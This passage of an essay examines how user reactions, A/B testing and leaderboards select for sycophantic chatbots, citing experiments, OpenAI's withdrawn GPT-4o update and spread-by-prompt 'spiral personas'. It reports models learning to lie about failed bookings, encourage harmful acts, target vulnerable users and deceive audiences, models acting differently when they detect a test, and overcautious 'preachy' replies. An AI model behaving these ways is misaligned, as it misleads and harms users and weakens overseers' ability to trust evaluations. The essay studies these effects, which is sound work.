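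When a company trains on live reactions, its users do the selecting instead. They judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and may reward a response by coming back as well as by rating it. Of the datasets above, Chatbot Arena is the closest to this, and it had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. But its voters compare two responses side by side, so they can notice flattery that they might miss in a single answer.

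Fixed data also show the effect of only one round of preference training, whereas a company may repeat the training for each new version. In Chatbot Arena, a response with unwarranted agreement beat one without it 55% of the time. At β = 1, one round of training on that preference would raise unwarranted agreement from 30% to about 35%, a change that a small study could easily miss. Five rounds would raise it to roughly 55% if each version started at the previous version's level and the developer did nothing to correct the increase.

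## What models learn when users' reactions are the reward

Users give a company feedback when they press a thumbs-up button, send another message, close the app or return the next day. The company can train a model on these reactions without paying raters. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up data for the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. Whether such training makes flattery more common depends first on how people react when a chatbot flatters them about personal matters.

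### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings on a seven-point scale were with the sycophantic replies.

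| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

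People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A warm, human-like tone did not change how far the replies swayed people, so the effect came from the endorsement itself.

A weakness of the comparison is that the alternative to flattery was disapproval. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, the critical chatbot in the live experiment was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they liked being praised. After a single conversation, they also reported only an intention to return.

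*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots in random order. One was sycophantic, one was challenging, and one was neutral, offering several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When asked which one they most wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Since they could have avoided criticism by choosing the neutral chatbot, the preference for affirmation is more than a dislike of criticism, at least after three exchanges with each chatbot.

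People also prefer agreement when they discuss politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who consistently preferred chatbots that affirmed their views to ones that challenged them. In the first experiment, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, most of the 1,083 participants discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their view, challenged it or had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs instead.

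*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. Experiments with deliberately sycophantic chatbots may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary ones in a short conversation.

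A later experiment with 1,183 people separated the effects of an agreeable chatbot's validation from those of its one-sided facts. People enjoyed the conversation more because the chatbot validated them, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly because it gave them one-sided facts. A company that rewarded enjoyment would therefore select for validation, and would select for one-sided facts only if they accompanied it. Users would be unlikely to correct this through their ratings, since participants considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

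### When people notice flattery

Some kinds of sycophancy put people off. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and rated the chatbot's behaviour. Their ratings separated into uncritical agreement, excitement about the conversation, and obsequiousness, meaning excessive flattery and eagerness to please. The table shows how each correlated with trust in the chatbot and the wish to use it, in samples of 291 and 295 people.

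| Perceived behaviour | Correlation with trust | Correlation with intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Excitement | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |

These are only correlations. Participants who already disliked a chatbot may have been quicker to call its replies flattery. Participants were also judging flattery aimed at somebody else, which is probably easier to spot than flattery aimed at oneself.

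If the pattern holds for users, training on their reactions would discourage fawning but do little to discourage uncritical agreement. The chatbot could drop the gushing praise and still agree uncritically, as in the earlier example, where raters who hated effusive responses ended up selecting for mild ones.

Distrust doesn't necessarily protect people either. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and were less inclined to return than those who believed a person had, but a sycophantic reply swayed them just as much. So a low rating doesn't show that a response did little harm.

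Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that research on sycophancy has largely left out how people perceive it. The studies they review, from 2022 to 2024, test such things as whether a model changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?", but none measures whether a person would find the change sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues suggest calling such behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless someone has checked how people see it. The experiments with users fill part of this gap. The gap matters for selection because users can only reward or punish a trait that affects their reactions, and benchmark scores don't show which traits do.

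### Rewarding replies on a companion app

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used these users' engagement as a reward. The researchers trained a reward model on the app's conversations. In the simplest version, a response counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. Other versions counted a response as bad if the user asked for a new one, or used the star ratings that the app sometimes requested.

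The researchers then used best-of-N selection on the chatbot's replies, with N set to four in the first tests. They compared randomly chosen groups of users with and without this step, usually over 12 hours. The step made conversations longer. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain, which reached 50% with 24 million examples. The best version made conversations up to 70% longer.

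The researchers also followed new users for 30 days, with at least 10,000 in each group. The reward model increased retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. This is a relative increase, so a retention rate of 10% would have become more than 13%.

Because Irvine and colleagues assigned users at random, they could conclude that the reward model caused the extra use. But they did not measure flattery or its effects on users, so the result doesn't show that flattery caused the increase. A response that ends with a question or breaks off at an exciting point in a story would also draw another message.

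The chatbot learned nothing in these tests, because its weights stayed the same. The reward model chose among four responses, so a trait found in 1% of the chatbot's responses could appear in at most 3.9% of those that users saw, and that share would fall back to 1% if the company switched the reward model off. Irvine and colleagues proposed a "data fly-wheel" as the next step, in which the company would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. Each version of the chatbot would then inherit what users had rewarded in the previous one, so small gains could accumulate.

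### Training repeatedly on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such a loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models in place of real users. They started with a version of Llama 3 that had already gone through safety training. In each round, they took the conversations that had pleased or displeased the simulated users most, treated them as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and trained the model on them. The new model then produced the conversations for the next round.

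The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and in each type of conversation the simulated users rewarded something harmful:

- Some users wanted support for a plan to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. The model learned to encourage them and to leave out the consequences.
- Other users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
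- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to push them towards it.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

The original model had behaved well almost all the time, except in some conversations with undecided users. This makes the speed of the change surprising, since selection can only increase responses that a model already gives. Williams and colleagues suggest that training amplified subtle differences between acceptable responses. Each round would favour slightly more indulgent responses, so the next would start from a model that gave them more often. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew more extreme.

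Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first test with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

The formula for reward training shows how a model can learn to encourage a small minority of vulnerable users more often, even when encouragement scores worse with most users. Suppose encouragement starts as 1% of a model's responses to all users, and scores 1 point higher than sensible advice with the 2% who are vulnerable and 1 point lower with the other 98%. If the model can't distinguish the two groups, encouragement scores 0.96 points lower on average and becomes rarer. If it can, then at β = 4 encouragement rises from 1% to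 36% of responses to the vulnerable users and almost disappears for everyone else. Its overall share falls to about 0.7%, so a test that averaged over all users would show an improvement.

Standard tests could also miss the problem in the experiments, where the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on evaluations of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training to each round improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

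### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Companies also compete with each other for the same audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In each of the three settings, greater success came with more deceptive or harmful content:

- Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.
- Vote share rose by 4.9%, disinformation by 22.3% and populist rhetoric by 12.5%.
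- Social media engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and the promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%.

This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are increases over each model's starting rate, so they don't measure how common deception became. A rise of 188.6% could take disinformation from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 20% to 58%. It is also unclear how much the deception contributed to the gains. Training may have made the models write more vividly or make more claims, and some of the falsehoods may have been a side effect.

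| Study | What earned the reward | Time span | What increased | Real users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Another message from the user, in the simplest version | One reply for the reward; 12 hours and 30 days for the tests | Conversation length and retention | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated thumbs-up ratings | One or two turns | Lies, manipulation and extreme agreement | No |
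| El and Zou | Simulated sales, votes and engagement | The audience's immediate response | Success with the audience, and deception | No |

Real users respond to optimised chatbots by using them more, and training on simulated users' reactions can teach a model to manipulate those users. But none of these three studies trained a model's weights on real users' reactions and then measured whether the model flattered users more.

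### Whether longer-term satisfaction would be a safer reward

Williams and colleagues attribute part of the problem to myopia. A user may reward a response long before its harm becomes apparent, and current training methods maximise the immediate reward. Rewarding a model for how satisfied its users are weeks later might be safer, but that depends on what the company asks them.

Even a long-term measure such as 30-day retention would reward a chatbot for making people dependent on it. Asking users how much they like the chatbot might not work much better. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better after them, than users of the neutral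 one did. They also felt increasingly understood by it, so there was little sign that they were tiring of the affirmation.

Users of the sycophantic chatbot were, however, slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral chatbot. They spent no less time with others, and the three chatbots did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being. The difference in satisfaction was small and was not one of the study's main outcomes. The researchers had also chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Still, a company that asked these users only about the chatbot would have preferred the sycophantic version and missed their lower satisfaction with their social interactions.

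The effects of heavy chatbot use are hard to measure because the people who use a chatbot most may differ from other users to begin with. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and MIT studied 981 people and more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. They measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial was randomised, so a difference between the assigned groups can show what the assignment caused. A correlation between loneliness and the amount of use does not establish that use causes loneliness, since some people turn to chatbots because they are lonely.

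If a company rewarded the responses given to users who reported feeling less lonely a month later, it might end up favouring whatever its chatbot tends to say to sociable people, whether or not that helps anyone. To find out which version of the chatbot made people less lonely, the company would have to assign versions to users at random.

Waiting to collect ratings also makes it harder to know which responses to reward. A user may have read hundreds of responses in a month, and many other things will have affected how they feel. A later rating also doesn't help if the harm takes even longer to appear. In the simulation with undecided users, users gave the better ratings after they had acted on the advice. The delay made matters worse, because the model received more reward for getting people to do something they would enjoy at first. A model trained on a month of reactions would also have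 more time to change what its users want.

Long-term measures are easier to use for comparing finished versions of a chatbot than for training one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction, a company would need about 400 people in each group, a small number for a product with millions of users. Choosing among a handful of candidates also gives a model much less opportunity to exploit flaws in the survey than training on the answers would.

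## How companies choose which models to release, keep and retire

If a company trains several versions of a chatbot and uses people's reactions to choose which one to release, their taste for flattery can affect the choice even when it had no part in the training. The best-documented case is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI explained what had happened in two public statements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the decision for the New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

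### How a flattering version won

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Some staff objected because they had previously judged products by whether the technology impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those on some ChatGPT users. One version, which staff called HH, did best. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

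A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH out in conversation, a step that staff called a "vibe check". The team thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". It adds that OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release test for it. Managers weighed good test results against the testers' impressions and released HH.

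OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

Users liked HH in the A/B tests but complained about it days later. This can happen because each person in a test sees only their own conversations, and the company looks at totals of ratings and visits. After the release, people could compare screenshots, and praise is less convincing when everyone else is getting it too. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't show that most people disliked HH.

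### Selection in training and among finished versions

Users' reactions first influenced the April update during training, when OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company says this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing only the weights of two rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering response 0.6 lower than a plain one, and the thumbs-up reward scores it 1 higher. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total, flattery scores 0.28 lower overall. By the formula for reward training, at β = 2, flattery falls from 30% of responses to 20%. If the developer instead weights the two rewards equally, flattery scores 0.2 higher overall and rises from 30% of responses to 39%.

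The second point was the choice among finished versions. Here selection has much less to work with, because there are only a few candidates. Suppose the candidates' levels of flattery follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and flattery has a correlation of r with success in the A/B test. If the company releases the best of five candidates, the expected rise in flattery is about

1.16 × r × s

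where 1.16 is the average height, in standard deviations, of the highest of five random draws. With a correlation of 0.5, the released version would flatter more than the average candidate by 0.58 standard deviations. Testing 20 candidates instead of five would raise this only to 0.93. If all the candidates had learned from the same thumbs-up data, they might also be similarly flattering, which would make s small. Most of the increase would then have come from training.

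OpenAI has not published how much the candidates differed in flattery, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from training and how much from choosing HH. It is also not certain that HH won because it flattered. The update changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data, and people may have come back for those changes. The evidence about training is stronger. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's own investigation concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

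The two kinds of selection also call for different remedies. A company that gives thumbs-up ratings less weight in training may still pick the most flattering candidate because users return to it. If every candidate has already learned to flatter, ignoring return rates when choosing a version won't remove the flattery.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI restored GG, an update from late March, and described GG's responses as more balanced. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG instead of returning to a version from before the problem because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding.

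GG's sycophancy survived because it came with useful abilities. Complaints had led the company to withdraw the version that flattered users obviously and keep GG, which flattered them less noticeably.

GG was again the version that most people used. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from this count how often the chatbot caused a crisis, or how many of the cases would have occurred with a less sycophantic version. Some of the cases began before the April update. Adam Raine, a California teenager, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March and died by suicide in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

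### How GPT-4o returned and why it did not last

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in most users' accounts. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. People protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some people saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote of a persona they had named, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For such users, copying a prompt or chat history to another model would not have preserved the character.

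The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to represent ChatGPT's users. Lai also warns that they were writing for an audience and may have exaggerated their grief. Part of the anger was about losing a choice. Of the 31 posts that described the change as "forced" or in similar terms, 52% also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. Lai treats this as suggestive because so few posts used these terms, but it means that removing a less flattering model might have provoked some of the same protest.

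Wu (2026) studied the movement for longer in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts into categories Wu had defined. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its manner or the quality of its responses, and 28% said that nothing could replace it. Only 2% of all the posts the language model could interpret were mainly about alternatives. The sample is broader than Lai's, but it has the same bias towards committed supporters, as its 6,270 accounts posted about ten times each on average.

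Neither study measured whether people missed the flattery itself. GPT-4o's supporters valued its warmth and its acceptance of them, which can accompany sycophancy but are not the same thing. The episode does show that attachment can keep a model in service. GPT-4o remained available until 13 February 2026, about six months after it stopped being the default. A company may find it harder to retire a persona that people love than one that is merely useful, so any trait that creates attachment could help a model last longer.

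Users' attachment to GPT-4o did not protect it for long. When OpenAI (2026) announced its retirement, the company wrote that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates how many people preferred it, since most of ChatGPT's users don't pay and could not have chosen it. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. Many people also never change a default setting. Wu notes that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This made GPT-4o less reliable for the conversations its supporters cared about.

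GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence that the model stopped spreading because it harmed users. OpenAI retired several other models on the same day, including the original GPT-5, which was less sycophantic. Companies routinely replace old models because newer ones are more capable and because keeping each model running takes staff and computers.

Some of GPT-4o's character also outlasted it. OpenAI says that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose styles such as "Friendly" and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's designers were reproducing qualities that they knew users missed. This is closer to deliberate design than to copying a successful version, and it can pass on a trait even if the new model inherits none of the old one's weights. The new model need not inherit the sycophancy if designers can separate it from the warmth,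 but the experiments in which training for warmth made models confirm more false beliefs suggest that this takes deliberate effort.

### When the public votes on models

Companies also compete for places on public leaderboards. The best known is LMArena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena. Visitors vote between pairs of answers, and LMArena converts the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. A model that leads another by 400 points is expected to win ten votes against it for every one it loses.

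Voters can rarely check every claim in an answer, so length, layout and a friendly tone can win votes. Unwarranted agreement helps too, but probably not much. At the 55% win rate from the Chatbot Arena data, a model with this advantage in every vote would gain about 35 points over an otherwise equal rival. If it had the advantage in only one vote in ten, it would gain about 3.5 points, which could still separate two closely matched models.

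In April 2025, Meta advertised that its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena. The ranked version was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta released a different version to the public, which LMArena later ranked around 32nd. Voters had favoured the chatty style, but their votes did not make it more common in the model that developers could download and build on.

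LMArena responded by tightening its rules on what companies may submit. Its rankings now also adjust for response length and formatting, which reduces the reward for style. This adjustment does little about sycophancy, because an answer can agree with the voter without being longer or using more bullet points.

### Pressures against flattery

Public complaint was the fastest check on HH, and it took three days. The complaints worked because the flattery was crude enough for people to ridicule. Users are less likely to complain about a chatbot that merely takes their side in a quarrel, because they may think it is right.

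Lawsuits respond to more serious harm, but later and more selectively. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five suits over deaths. A company can reduce that risk by detecting users in danger, without making its chatbot less flattering to everyone. OpenAI now scans conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm, can alert parents, and suggests breaks during long sessions. After GPT-5's release, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Measures for these groups could prevent the worst outcomes but leave the milder effects on everyone else, such as being less willing to apologise.

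The first American laws on companion chatbots have a similar focus. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to remind users that they are talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither limits flattery.

Some customers have reason to pay for a model that disagrees with them. A software company that buys a coding assistant loses money if the assistant approves a faulty design, and the company can often discover the fault by running the code. Commercial pressure for models that disagree should be strongest where mistakes are expensive and easy to detect. It is weakest in conversations about relationships or personal plans, where the user may never learn that the advice was bad.

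Businesses built on companionship can also fail. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. The harm may not be the only cause, since a company can also go bankrupt because its running costs exceed what its users will pay. Even if legal costs caused the bankruptcy, rivals would learn that such lawsuits are expensive, not that flattery is unprofitable.

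The most direct check is a test that can stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a model, even when A/B results look good. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Testing models for sycophancy before release limits selection for flattery but does not end it. Suppose five candidates score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for sycophancy, users return more often to higher scorers, and the company rejects anything above 7. If it then picks the remaining candidate that users return to most, it will release the one that scores 6. That model flatters much less than the users' favorite, but more than the two others that passed. If the company chooses this way every time, sycophancy will tend to settle just below the limit. The result depends on where the company sets the limit and on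 what the test can detect.

Commercial pressure can also work against safer models. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

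### Whether sycophancy has risen or fallen

Developers' own tests mostly show that sycophancy has fallen since the spring of 2025. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 (64% lower) for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons at length before answering.

Anthropic's models changed less consistently from one release to the next. *Deconstruct* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's tests that Anthropic published at its release in May 2025. According to the card, Opus 4 was somewhat more likely than the earlier Sonnet 3.7 to "enthusiastically reinforce the user's values". Anthropic later found that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026).

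| Older model | Newer model | Sycophancy in the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Somewhat higher on a related measure |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5, main version | 64% lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude 4.5 models | 70–85% lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 | "Markedly improved" |
| Earlier Claude models | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Lower |

The last two rows come from system cards that Anthropic published in June and September 2026. The companies used different tests and changed them over time, so the rows don't form a single scale, and multiplying the reductions would not show how much less sycophantic a 2026 model is than GPT-4o.

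Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two forms of the same model, describes the company's current test. One language model plays the user in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios that range from routine requests to attempts at misuse. Another model scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. Excessive praise, agreement or apology counts as sycophancy if the user did not ask for it. The sycophancy score covers every session, even those where flattery is unlikely to come up, so Anthropic advises using the scores to compare models and not to judge how common a behaviour is.

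The test has weaknesses that matter especially for sycophancy. Most sessions are in English, and few are long. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and some of the people Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe were talking to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The judge was also an earlier Claude model, which could fail to flag the kinds of agreement it is prone to itself.

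Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a measurement Anthropic made by examining its models' internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a substantive choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the models' behaviour. If models flatter less when they detect a test, some of the improvement would not carry over to real users.

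Other kinds of deference can increase while sycophancy falls. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic towards users than its predecessors, but more willing than recent Claude models to say something false when a developer instructed it to and the harm seemed low.

Even with these reservations, the reductions are large and appear at two companies that measure sycophancy differently, so they are unlikely to all be artefacts. They also bear on the concern that breeders' control offers little protection against a trait that pleases the people doing the choosing. That concern fairly described OpenAI in April 2025, when its launch process had no sycophancy test. Sycophancy became rarer once developers began to measure it and train against it, although nothing suggests that users had stopped liking it.

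### Complaints that models have overcorrected

A developer that penalises agreement can end up with a model that disagrees too readily or lectures its users. Some users of GPT-5 called it cold. OpenAI conceded in January 2026 that ChatGPT's responses could be overly cautious or "preachy" and promised to change this. Anthropic measures the same fault under the name "wet blanket", meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. It rose slightly in Sonnet 5, which had improved markedly on sycophancy. Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 on this measure and on warmth and humour.

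A chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, for example by correcting a mistake kindly. Anthropic's definition of warmth explicitly includes a positive attitude towards a user the model disagrees with. But if training against sycophancy also reduces warmth, users have a legitimate reason to prefer the more sycophantic model, and a company that responds to their preference may bring the sycophancy back.

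Users' impressions of what changed may also be wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. It compared GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult conversations and scored 2,100 responses. The three models' empathy scores did not differ significantly. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but gave less safe advice. In a conversation with a minor about self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 out of 10 for recognising the crisis when the minor first disclosed it, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. The study suggests that people experienced the newer model's alertness as a lack of empathy. The test is imperfect because most people who complained were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5, not the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 14 conversations could miss a modest difference.

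OpenAI has responded to the complaints by letting people choose how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. This relieves the pressure to make one persona that pleases everybody, and it lets users who dislike flattery avoid it. But users who most enjoy affirmation can also choose a persona that gives them more of it. A company that tested only its default settings could then report that sycophancy had fallen, even though the users most attracted to it were getting as much as before.

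## How users and AI agents pass personas on

Users can keep a persona they like without relying on a company, by saving or sharing the text that produces it. In 2025 many people did this with "spiral personas", characters that claim to have awakened and talk mystically about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). She had set out to study people who became psychotic while using chatbots, but after going through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts by hand, she concluded that psychosis was the exception in a much wider pattern.

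### From awakening to shared project

In a typical case, a user reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT had "awakened". In May the user introduced the persona on forums about AI sentience and posted a long manifesto written by the persona. Users called a person and their persona a "dyad". The user posted less and less about earlier interests, and by June the pair had often started a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts for bringing out more personas. By July some users posted almost nothing but the AI's words, and users copied messages back and forth so that two personas could converse. The timing and order varied between cases.

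Users spread personas with texts they called seeds and spores. A seed is a short prompt meant to produce this type of persona in a new conversation. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. A spore is a stored description of one persona, which lets a user restore that persona after a chat ends or move it to another model. Most users kept their spores to themselves, but some posted them widely.

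The personas nearly always first appeared in ChatGPT, probably in GPT-4o, and often suggested moving to another model. One commenter on Lopez's essay described condensing long transcripts into a short text that brought back the same persona in Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Models that reason at length before answering tended to drop the character.

Lopez dates the surge in cases to the start of April 2025. The flattering release that OpenAI withdrew later that month came too late to have caused it, and a memory feature that arrived on 10 April came slightly too late. She therefore suspects the update of 27 March, which appears to be GG, the version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. If she is right, the rollback brought back the version that had set off the surge. The timing is weak evidence, because users often dated an awakening only afterwards and OpenAI may have tested the memory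 feature on some people before releasing it.

### How common spiral personas were

Lopez could see only what people posted publicly, and she didn't know how many others had had similar conversations. Striking cases were also easier to notice. She alone decided which accounts fitted the pattern and which personas harmed their users. She judged that most did, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs, but readers can't check this because she described few of those beliefs, to avoid exposing the people who held them.

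In CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up from March 2026, Lopez reports that about 30% of cases led to a project. Her way of finding cases could have inflated this figure. If only 5% of personas led to a project, but users with a project were eight times as likely to post where she would see them, about 30% of the cases she found would involve a project.

According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Lopez later estimated that cases had reached roughly 10,000 during 2025 across Reddit, Discord and three other platforms. That would be one case for every 19,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users cited in her original essay. The estimate is uncertain and leaves out people who never posted.

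About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. Posts fell sharply after the model's final retirement in February 2026, but about half of the accounts she had first recorded were still active in August 2026. TechRepublic attributes the fall in posts to reporting by The Verge. The other figures all come from Lopez, so they don't independently confirm her study.

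### Three explanations of the spread

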